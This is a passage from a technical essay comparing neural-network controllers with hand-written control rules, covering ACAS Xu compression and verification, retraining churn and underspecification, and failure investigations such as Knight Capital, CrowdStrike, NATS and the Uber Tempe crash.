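ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. It takes seven inputs, including the intruder's distance and direction, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advisory. The original table covered a grid of 120 million points over these inputs, with a score for each of the five advisories at every point, and filled hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping points where the scores change smoothly reduced it to just over 2 GB, which is still too much for older certified aircraft computers.

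Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to fit the table into less than 120 MB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A network with about 600,000 weights and biases was 2.4 MB and differed in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million grid points. But it took 50 times as long to run, so the researchers replaced it with 45 networks of about 11,000 weights and biases each. Each combination of previous advisory and vertical timing has its own network, and only one runs at a time.

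The networks lost some of the designers' intent when they copied the table. When two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, a penalty in the table stops the system from declaring too early that the conflict is over. The penalty begins abruptly at the 4,000-foot threshold, and the networks reproduced this jump badly because they are continuous functions. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' output with an explicit formula, in effect restoring a written rule alongside the networks.

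Designers use the online costs to tune the system, for instance to keep it from ending a strong turn advisory too soon. These costs changed the table's advice as intended but had much less effect on the networks. Training had penalised the networks more for underestimating the best action and for overestimating the others. This preserved the table's choices but also widened the gap between the best action and the next best, so a small adjustment could no longer change the choice. The researchers then retrained the networks with the online costs included.

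They tested each version in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Penalty moved outside the networks | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Online costs included in training | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

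The final networks were about as safe as the table. The rates in the first column correspond to about 1,472 and 1,451 near-collisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The networks still reversed their advice more often than the table did. The first set of networks was 25% more dangerous than the table. The researchers traced much of the added danger to two specific causes, although nobody had worked out what any hidden unit did, because they could compare the networks with the table and see exactly where they differed.

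### Checking a network without understanding it

Simulated encounters can miss a dangerous state that lies between the tested ones. The pump network shows how a proof can cover those states too. The condition, already checked for the written rule, is that the pump must run whenever the level is above 80%. With the pump off, units 1, 3, 5 and 7 are active at every level from 80% to 100%, and the other four give zero. The output is then a straight line, *y* = 2.83*x* − 2.24, which is 0.024 at 80% and rises from there. It therefore stays positive at every level in the range, including those between the 2,002 cases in the spreadsheet.

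With the pump running, unit 6 switches off at 87.5% and no other unit changes, so the proof splits into two cases. The output is 2.00*x* − 0.41 below that level and 2.32*x* − 0.69 above it, and its lowest value is 1.19, at 80%. Only three of the 256 possible combinations of units occur at these levels. The proof does not depend on knowing what unit 6 is for.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) automated this kind of reasoning and applied it to prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each. Each unit has two cases, so checking every combination would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Like the model checker for PLC code, it searches for an input that breaks the stated property, but it temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input. It repairs these mismatches one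 at a time, and considers a unit's two cases separately only after repeated repairs. Often it needed to do this for only about 10% of the units.

The researchers tested ten properties. For 42 networks, Reluplex proved that they never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within a certain range of distances and speeds. Another property required that a distant, much slower intruder never make "clear of conflict" the worst-scored option. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property. Five checks ran out of time, including 4 of the 45 for a single property. Checking that property took more than four and a half days of computing in total.

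Reluplex also found an error in one network. When the aircraft were well separated vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this disagreement with the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Engineers could name the two rules they changed in TCAS, whereas the researchers had an exact input that produced the network's wrong advice but no specific rule to edit.

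Some of the proven properties are very narrow. One covers head-on encounters at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet in which both aircraft fly at 960 feet a second or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn to help much. Proving that the network never reports "clear of conflict" there rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that following the network's advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues suggested showing that by combining their method with the safe regions for ACAS X. They also acknowledged that, because of rounding errors in their tool, its results lacked the full certainty of a mathematical proof.

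### How far does this carry?

Many plant controllers are about the size of the ACAS Xu networks. The larger chemical-process network has 384 hidden units, compared with 300 in each network that Reluplex checked. Size alone would probably not stop an engineer from proving some properties of such a controller, if she could wait hours or days for an answer.

Bigger networks are harder to verify. Checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the work can double with each extra unit that needs splitting. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on earlier methods that split every unit. Researchers have since made the ACAS Xu networks a standard benchmark and verified about 50 safety-related properties, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for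 Collision-Free Flight* by Genin, Papusha and colleagues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to the convolutional networks used for images, still cites the ACAS Xu results as the sign that the method could work on real-world networks. The Sokoban network is about a hundred times the size of one ACAS Xu network.

A controller also makes many decisions in a row, and Genin and colleagues list their combined effect as one of the main difficulties. They ask whether anyone can verify the safety of a neural collision avoidance system even in principle. To prove that the tank never overflows, for example, an engineer would have to model the inflow, the sensor and the pump's start as well as the network. Verifying a PLC program raises the same problem, because checking one scan of the program doesn't cover the plant's response either.

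ACAS Xu also has two advantages that other learned controllers may lack. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. A controller that works from camera images has no input called "intruder", and nobody can easily list all the images that contain one. The second advantage is that the developers had a complete table of intended advice for the network to copy. A network trained by trial and error has no such table, so engineers have to find its mistakes by stating properties it should satisfy and running simulations.

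Engineers can't always compute a table to check a learned controller against. Corteguera (2020) explains that dynamic programming for collision avoidance has to divide continuous quantities into steps and treat horizontal and vertical movement separately, which limits how many variables it can use. Adding a variable with ten possible values to the ACAS Xu grid would raise it from 120 million points to 1.2 billion. A complete table for a plant with dozens of sensors would be impossible to compute, so its engineers would have to judge a learned controller without one.

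## What changes when a controller is retrained, and what changes when rules are patched?

Engineers corrected TCAS by editing two rules, while the researchers who found an error in an ACAS Xu network planned to retrain it. According to the claim about stability, only the engineers could know what their correction would leave unchanged.

A learned controller with frozen weights will produce the same action from the same inputs in ten years' time, as the pump rule will. But the plant may change. If a worn pump takes four minutes instead of two to reach full flow, the level can rise 8 points after the start signal. With a sensor error of 3 points, a tank whose pump is set to start at 80% can then reach 91%. Both the written rule and the frozen network would need an update.

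Most updates to learned controllers happen away from the plant. Engineers train a new version, test it and install it, so they have both versions and can compare them. Some controllers instead keep adjusting their weights during operation, so nobody can test the exact version that will be running tomorrow. Conventional adaptive controllers have the same problem because they retune their own gains. The EUROCAE standard excludes this problem for now, since it covers only weights that stay fixed in service. The evidence below is about periodic retraining.

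### Comparing two versions

If an engineer changes 80 to 75 in the written pump rule, a comparison tool shows her one changed line. She can work out in her head that the pump will now start at levels from 75.1% to 80%, where it used to stay off. This changes the outcome in 50 of the 2,002 cases in the spreadsheet.

A list of changed weights is a much poorer guide to how the pump's behavior has changed. Suppose she doubles the weights and bias going into every hidden unit of the pump network and halves each output weight. This changes 32 of the 33 numbers, but the halving cancels the doubling and the pump behaves exactly as before. Raising only the final bias, to −0.98, changes 127 of the 2,002 decisions. She wanted 42 of these, which start the pump earlier, but the other 85 keep it running at levels where the old version would have stopped it.

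To see what retraining changed in a network, engineers therefore have to run both versions and list the decisions that differ. This is easy when the only inputs are one level and one pump state, but for controllers with many inputs they have to test a sample. A solver like the one that checked ACAS Xu could in principle search for an input on which the two versions differ, but it would also struggle with larger networks.

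A list of changed lines is also incomplete, because it shows where someone edited the program but not everything the edit affects. A tool can trace those effects by following the variables. If the edited rung writes only to `pump`, the edit can change how other rungs respond to the same inputs only if they read `pump` or depend on a rung that does. Retraining sets no such limit in advance on which of a learned controller's outputs can change.

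### Two good versions can disagree

Churn occurs when a new version decides some cases differently from the old one, although overall performance is similar. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) connects churn to the existence of many different models that fit the same data almost equally well, so an update may replace one with another.

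Suppose that two versions each make the wrong yes-or-no decision in 5% of cases. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

5% + 5% − 2 × (share of cases in which both are wrong).

| Both versions wrong | Only the old version wrong | Only the new version wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.25% (independent errors) | 4.75% | 4.75% | 9.5% |
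| 0% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

A test report that gives only the error rate would be identical for all four rows. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) separates harmless churn from "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Even if the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, all of the new version's errors could be negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) says that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories to choose from.

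In 2016, Milani Fard and colleagues studied churn in classifiers that teams repeatedly improve and relaunch. Many predictions changed without getting better, which annoyed users and made it more expensive to tell whether a new version was an improvement. Their remedy was to pull each new classifier towards its predecessor during training. In 2018, *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* compared the predictions of the same network trained twice and showed that churn appears even when nobody has changed anything. Training two copies that also learn from each other's predictions cut the difference by 35%.

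Training can give different results each time because it starts from random weights and makes random choices along the way. A number called the seed determines these choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times with identical settings and ten different seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from two different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers Henderson's team reviewed used more than five seeds.

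Engineers who record the seed can usually get the same weights again by training with the same data, software and hardware, much as compiling the same code twice gives the same program. But training is still not stable, because adding a week of new data can change its course, just as a new seed would.

### What the tests leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explained why such differences can matter after testing. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models it returns is more or less arbitrary, but they may behave very differently under other conditions.

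The pump task can be underspecified too. Suppose an engineer trains a network to copy the written rule from a log that records levels only in steps of 5 points. The log shows the pump off at 80% and on at 85%. A network that starts the pump at 81% and one that starts it at 84% both fit the log perfectly, so no test drawn from the same log would tell them apart. But the pump must start by 83% to allow for sensor error and pump delay, so the second network could let the level pass 90%.

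Neural networks are not the only models with this problem. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate *β* and an average duration of infection *D*. Early on, cases grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with infections lasting 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 a day with infections lasting 2 days. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%. Anyone who can read the formula can see this ambiguity, but it is harder to see in a network.

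The team also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All of them scored very close to 75.9% on the standard test, but any two disagreed on about 16% of the images. On a harder set of photographs, which showed objects in unusual settings, pairs disagreed on 51%. On badly pixelated images, the spread in accuracy between classifiers was about 24 times as large as on the standard test.

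Those results come from image recognition, but researchers have since found similar effects in control policies. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for 18 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. Even policies that scored well took very different actions. In a task where a simulated cheetah had to run, one policy began with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

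Their remedy adjusts a setting called the temperature, *α*. The policy estimates a value *Q* for each action and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*α*). Suppose the policy from one training run estimates that *Q* is 0.2 higher for starting the pump than for waiting, and the policy from another run estimates that it is 0.2 lower. At a temperature of 0.05, the first policy starts the pump 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 55% and 45%. The two policies now behave similarly, but both choose almost at random.

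To limit this drawback, Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature only where two value estimates within the same run disagree, and lower it as the estimates converge. This reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold. The runs' average actions also moved closer together, so the extra randomness does not explain all of the reduction. With the strictest setting, performance fell by roughly 5% for one base algorithm and by more than 10% for the other.

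Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, could compare policies exactly because their task was small. A simulated taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to copy the same optimal policy, changing only the seed, and used a model checker to work out every state that each network could reach. Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always finished. The other 18 failed at least some of the time. The researchers then gave more jobs to five of the 82:

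| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The figures are the probability of finishing every job. The checker worked within the conditions it covered, catching all 18 bad networks. It could not tell the good ones apart because they differed only in situations that never arise with five jobs. A hand-written taxi program might also fail on the sixth job, but recompiling it would not change how it failed.

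Results from real robots are more mixed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a 2026 comparison of learning methods on a cheap robot arm, found that one method scored 6 out of 10 with one seed and 0 with another, then 0 again on a second test. The researchers detected no difference between models trained with another method, but ten attempts per test are too few to reveal small differences. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds produced policies that turned a peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on hardware. The researchers trained several policies, added noise to their actions, and kept the one that performed best with the noise.

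### Correcting one fault in a network

Engineers often want to correct one bad behaviour and leave the rest alone, as they would with a patch. A simple way to try this is to continue training on examples of the correct behaviour. *AeroRSI* (2026), which is about drones that follow spoken or written directions, describes how a policy trained only on such repairs tends to pick up their general habits, such as frequent turns, and apply them on parts of the flight that needed no repair. *AeroRSI* therefore also trains on situations that were already fine, using the current policy's own actions as the right answers.

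*ContinualDrive* (2026) measured this kind of damage in a learned driving planner by updating it on one group of traffic scenarios at a time and checking its planned paths in the others. One method trained only small added modules, called adapters. When its last update was on a group labelled "stationary", the average error on the six other groups grew by about 8 metres. Full retraining did less damage than the adapters in all three runs, so changing fewer parameters gave no protection. Replaying old examples during the update mostly removed the problem, except when the stationary group came first. The study left out a common stabilising technique and did not test whether it would have prevented the collapse.

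Old examples also helped in *REDIRECT* (2026), which aimed to remove bad habits from robot policies. Training on the corrections alone gave a success rate of 39%, and adding retained examples raised it to 86%. For one policy, the correction took about 15 minutes of computing, compared with nearly 16 hours for full retraining. These methods bring retraining closer to patching, but they protect the old behaviour only where someone has kept examples of it. Julian and colleagues took another approach for ACAS Xu, moving one penalty out of the networks and into a written formula that engineers can edit separately.

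### Small edits with distant effects

Small changes to written software can also cause large failures far from the edit. The two best-documented cases involved systems outside plants that followed rules people had written.

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code that reused the flag that once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but not to the eighth.

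On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to SEC (2013).

A list of changed lines would not have revealed the fault on the eighth server, because nothing on that server had changed. Comparing the eight servers would have revealed it at once. The opacity came from neglect. The SEC found that Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read such messages.

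During the failure, the list of recent changes misled Knight's staff. They had just installed new code, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old function, and they began to send unwanted orders too. The staff had all the code and could read it, but they could not find the cause in the time available. The SEC later traced the cause back seven years.

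The second case began with data that CrowdStrike sends to its security software in frequent updates, telling it what suspicious activity to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a feature released in February 2024 had a definition listing 21 input fields, while the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every early update used a wildcard for the last field, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. On 19 July, an update required it to check the 21st field, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines were stuck in reboot loops.

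A reviewer reading the July change would have seen a new search condition that used a field listed in the definition. The mistake was in code from February, which was not part of that change. CrowdStrike's validator was built on the same assumption that the field would be there, so it passed the update. Having written code did help afterwards, because CrowdStrike was able to develop a check that counts the fields on the same day as the failure. That check should catch any later mismatch of the same kind.

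A plant can fail in the same way. If a technician replaces the tank's level sensor with one that reports 0.8 instead of 80, the pump never starts, even though the pump rule hasn't changed.

These two cases show that a short list of edits can have a large effect. They can't show how often lists of changes help, because they are famous only because review failed, and nobody publishes a report when a colleague spots a wrong number before installation. Some plants also have no complete list, because engineers make undocumented changes on site.

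### Do the usual safeguards work for both?

A regression suite is a set of tests that engineers repeat after every change to check that old behaviour survives. With written code, they can sometimes rerun only the tests that touch the changed parts. After retraining, they have to rerun everything, though this takes little effort when the tests use a simulator. In either case, the suite can miss faults that appear only on inputs it leaves out. CrowdStrike's automated tests for the new feature used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and the taxi networks passed a check that never included a sixth job.

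Learned controllers offer one extra way to find useful tests. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained a second copy of each model on chemistry data and looked at where the two copies disagreed. On all eight datasets, these disagreements predicted which answers would flip on retraining better than the single model's uncertainty did. An engineer could do the same with a controller and examine the cases where the copies disagree by hand before installing either one.

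Shadow running means feeding live readings to the new version while the old one stays in control. It works for both kinds of controller but can hide a dangerous fault. For example, the old version might start the pump at 80% while the new one would never start it at all. When the tank reaches 80%, their outputs differ for one cycle of the program. The old version then switches the pump on, and the new one, which now receives the signal that the pump is running, also outputs "on". At the usual inflow the tank fills and empties every 1.8 hours, so with a 30-millisecond cycle the log contains one mismatch in about 216,000 decisions. A new version that starts the pump at 81% would produce the same log. An engineer could tell these two faults apart by reading a written rule, but with a network someone has to test levels that the old controller never lets the tank reach.

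Staged release puts the new version on a few machines first. CrowdStrike did not do this for the July update but has since introduced it. Staging would probably have limited the damage, because machines in the first group would have crashed almost immediately. Knight did install its code in stages, over several days from 27 July, but the faulty path was not used until trading under the new scheme began on 1 August. Staging therefore helps when a fault appears quickly, whether it comes from a patch or from training. It does little for the owner of a single plant, who has no second tank to try first.

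A network is simple to roll back because all its old behaviour is in one file of weights. But those weights must match the rest of the system. Running old weights with a new sensor scale could do as much harm as Knight did when it removed its new code.

Regulators have also begun to authorise changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices with AI functions to submit a predetermined change control plan, and published final guidance on such plans in December 2024. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and the risks and benefits it expects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new application each time.

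Such a plan suits retraining because it can limit behaviour without listing lines of code. For the tank, it could allow any new version that starts the pump between 50% and 83%, stops it before it runs dry, and passes a fixed set of sensor-failure tests. An engineer changing a written rule could work under the same plan, as the designers at Darlington did by verifying a range of values for a constant in advance. She can point to her new number to show that it is within the range. For a retrained network with many inputs, the owner needs a new proof or a large number of tests for every version.

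## After a failure, can the cause be reconstructed?

Knight Capital's staff removed the wrong code because they were trying to fix the failure before they understood it. An accident inquiry has more time, and it has to establish what happened moment by moment, which component did it, why that component acted as it did, and whether the proposed fix removes the cause.

Suppose the tank overflows because a corroded cable makes the level sensor read zero. A log would show the reading dropping and the pump switching off, as the rule requires, so the investigator would check the sensor and find the corroded cable. Replacing the cable would fix this fault, but another sensor failure could still cause an overflow, so she might also ask for an interlock.

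An investigator can get stuck on why a controller failed even when it runs on written code, as three well-documented failures show. People who consider learned controllers opaque expect investigators to have the same difficulty with them.

### A coding error with a window of milliseconds

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in eight US states and Canada without power. It began in the Ohio grid of the utility FirstEnergy, where three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down within 36 minutes. Control room operators didn't notice because their alarm software had stalled about 50 minutes before the first line failed, and nothing warned them that it had. The software moved to a backup computer while still stalled, and then the backup failed too. When technicians restarted the main computer, its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still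 stalled.

Investigators soon knew which component had failed, but finding out why took much longer. The alarm routine, part of GE Energy's XA/21 grid control system, alone had about a million lines of code. Poulsen (2004), in *Tracking the Blackout bug*, reports that about six GE staff worked on the problem with the utility and outside consultants. At first they couldn't rule out a computer worm that was spreading that week. They eventually reproduced the crash in a laboratory, but only by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms.

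About eight weeks after the blackout, investigators found a race condition, an error whose effect depends on which of two processes gets to shared data first. Suppose two processes add alarms to the same numbered list. Each looks up the next free line, writes its alarm there and then marks the line as used. If the second process looks up the line before the first has marked it, both write on the same line. In XA/21, a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only if the two processes overlapped within a window of a few milliseconds.

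FirstEnergy's account gives later dates. According to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, a company spokesman said the team had identified the error by late October, ten or eleven weeks after the blackout, and finished the fix on 19 November. By either account, specialists with the complete source code and the maker's help needed at least two months to explain one failure. Feeding the program the same alarms again would probably not have been enough to reproduce the failure, because it also depended on timing.

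GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities. The software had run for over three million hours without the error appearing, and a GE manager doubted that more testing would have found it. But once the team found the error, they could name it and correct it in every copy. The patch did not fix another weakness. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to report that its alarms had stopped, so any other fault that stalled them could also have gone unnoticed.

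The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body for grid reliability, attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to events such as the alarm processor failure that the race condition caused (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004). That is a reasonable view for a body that wants utilities to prevent outages through measures such as trimming trees near power lines. It also means that an inquiry can reach an official cause without explaining what any piece of software did.

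### The flight plan that stopped two computers

NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, had to explain a failure while it was still going on. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a computer that converts flight plans into the format used by the UK's control system received a plan for a transatlantic flight that it couldn't process. The computer shut itself down to avoid sending wrong information to controllers. The backup ran the same logic on separate hardware and also shut down, less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

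Staff then entered plans by hand, which was far too slow for a day with peaks of more than 800 plans an hour. NATS had to limit traffic, and about a quarter of the planned flights did not operate.

The engineers knew at once which system had stopped, but its log entry recorded only that something had gone wrong and when, not which flight plan was involved. According to NATS, engineers first restarted the software, then a more specialised engineer drove to the site to restart the hardware. Neither restart worked. Almost four hours after the failure, the engineers asked for more detailed logs. At 12:39, they called Comsoft, which had made the software, and by 12:58 Comsoft had isolated the message causing the trouble, though nobody yet knew why it did so. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

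Most of the delay came from an uninformative log and a late call to the supplier, both of which NATS could have avoided. NATS accepts in its report that calling earlier would probably have ended the disruption sooner.

The explanation came within days. The flight plan combined six attributes, which involved two waypoints with the same name, and the failure required all six. NATS's written requirements included logic that would have handled such a plan, but the manufacturer had accidentally left that part out of the code. An auditor who traced the requirements to the code, as the safety standards prescribe, might have found the omission without thinking of this flight plan.

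NATS draws a different lesson, saying that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict and that nobody can test for every scenario. Testing can indeed miss such a rare combination. The system had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without such a failure, and if one plan in 15 million has this combination, a test on a million randomly chosen plans has about a 6% chance of including one. But it is easier to find a requirement missing from the code by comparing the code with the requirements than by waiting for a plan that triggers the failure.

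By 6 September, NATS (2023) said a solution was already in place to prevent a recurrence, but it did not change the code until the night of 18–19 September. The change removes the fault that the inquiry found, and anyone with the code can check that the missing logic is now there. A different flight plan that neither computer could process might still stop both, so NATS also recommended better procedures for unexpected failures in general.

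### Half an explanation for Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched down. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of the people who weren't wearing seatbelts to the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

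The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the event to two components. The aircraft had three units that measured air data for other systems. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of them began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, while the other two kept working correctly. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, by commanding the aircraft to pitch down.

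The inquiry could explain what the flight control computers did. Their filter for bad values generally worked very well, but it could not cope with several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, according to the ATSB text quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Such a precise interval would be expected from a filter that ignores a unit for a fixed time after a spike, because a second spike can get through just as that time ends. The manufacturer redesigned the filter. In over 28 million flight hours on aircraft of this type and the related A340, this was the only known case in which the weakness had made one pitch down.

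The inquiry took three years and two months and never found out why the unit sent false data. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the conclusion that a "rare type of internal or external trigger event" had probably started the spikes. The ATSB considered a naval radio station near the flight path an unlikely cause, though some people suspected it, especially after a unit on another Qantas flight malfunctioned in the same area that December. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* also lists the finding that the unit's maker had not identified this kind of failure when it analysed how the unit might fail.

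The ATSB nevertheless said, according to FlightGlobal, that travellers could be confident that "the same type of accident will not reoccur". That confidence depends on the flight control computers, which should now ignore such spikes whatever causes them, although an air data unit could still produce them.

The alarm fault took months to find because it depended on timing, the flight plan fault took hours to isolate because the log was poor, and the trigger on flight 72 seems to have left no trace that would identify it. None of these difficulties arose because someone couldn't read the code. With written code, investigators may also disagree about whether software was a cause at all, as they did over Toyota's throttles.

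### What a plant records

Airliners have to carry flight recorders, but an ordinary factory machine may keep only a coarse log of its readings. Its programming tools don't make up for this. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Characteristics of Automation Systems* (Cabral and Zoitl, 2025) found that engineers debugging a PLC program can mainly watch its current state and override values by hand, for example to see what the program does when a switch reads as closed. Breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line, are hard to find or don't meet every need in automation. One reason is that pausing the program doesn't pause the machinery connected to it, so a furnace stays hot while its controller is stopped. Researchers are still developing replay, which runs a program again on recorded inputs.

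These limits matter most for brief faults. Suppose the tank is at 60% with the pump running, and an electrical disturbance makes the sensor read 15% for one program cycle of 30 milliseconds. The rule stops the pump. The next reading is 60% again, which is between the two thresholds, so the pump stays off until the level rises above 80%. A technician who connects a laptop sees a normal sensor reading and an idle pump. A log that samples the level once a second has only a 3% chance of containing the false reading.

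She can still work backwards from the written rule. If no other rung writes to the pump, only a reading below 20% can have stopped it. She can draw the same conclusion about the pump network from the 2,002 cases, which show that it never stops a running pump until the level is just below 20%. Working backwards is much harder when a controller has dozens of inputs, because many combinations of readings could have produced the same action.

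Recording every cycle would remove the need to guess. A controller with a 30-millisecond cycle runs 2.88 million cycles a day, so storing the level and pump state in five bytes per cycle would take about 14 MB a day. A plant with 1,000 signals of four bytes each would produce about 11.5 GB a day, which ordinary disks can hold. Where such a log is missing, the opacity is due to neglect, at least in new equipment.

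With a complete log, an engineer can replay either kind of controller. Replaying a PLC program also requires the starting values of its timers and memory, and a copy of any other program that shares its data. Replaying a network requires the weights in use at the time, the exact inputs it received after any scaling, and its stored state if it has a memory, as the compressor network does. If the network draws its actions at random, as the pendulum controller does in training, the log must also contain the random numbers. Different hardware may round the network's sums slightly differently, which could change a decision very close to a threshold.

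Replay is simpler for a network because all of its logic is in one file and it usually computes its output in a fixed sequence of steps. A race condition like the one in XA/21 is unlikely inside that calculation. But the network gets its inputs from ordinary software, where a race condition could still occur, and replaying the network alone would not reveal it. If a company overwrites the old weights when it retrains, it can no longer replay earlier failures.

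### Tempe, second by second

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was on board to watch the road and intervene. Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version and reconstructs how the system labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

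| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
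| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The Tempe record gives a full account of what happened, while the NATS log did not identify the flight plan. Investigators could read the Tempe record because Uber's system passed labels and predicted paths from one stage to the next. A controller that turned camera images straight into steering commands would not produce such labels unless its designers added them.

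Much of the explanation for the Uber crash lies in written rules. Each time the system changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without those positions, it could not tell that the pedestrian was walking across the road, so it used a default assumption for the new label, such as that a bicycle follows its lane. It assumed that anything labelled "other" stood still. It also had no default for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

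Other rules determined what the car did in the last 1.2 seconds. At that point it was going 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), and from the recorded speeds it was about 22 metres from her. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared.

The software limited braking to 7 m/s². When a situation needed harder braking than that, the software held back all braking for one second, in case the alarm was false. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator started steering 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

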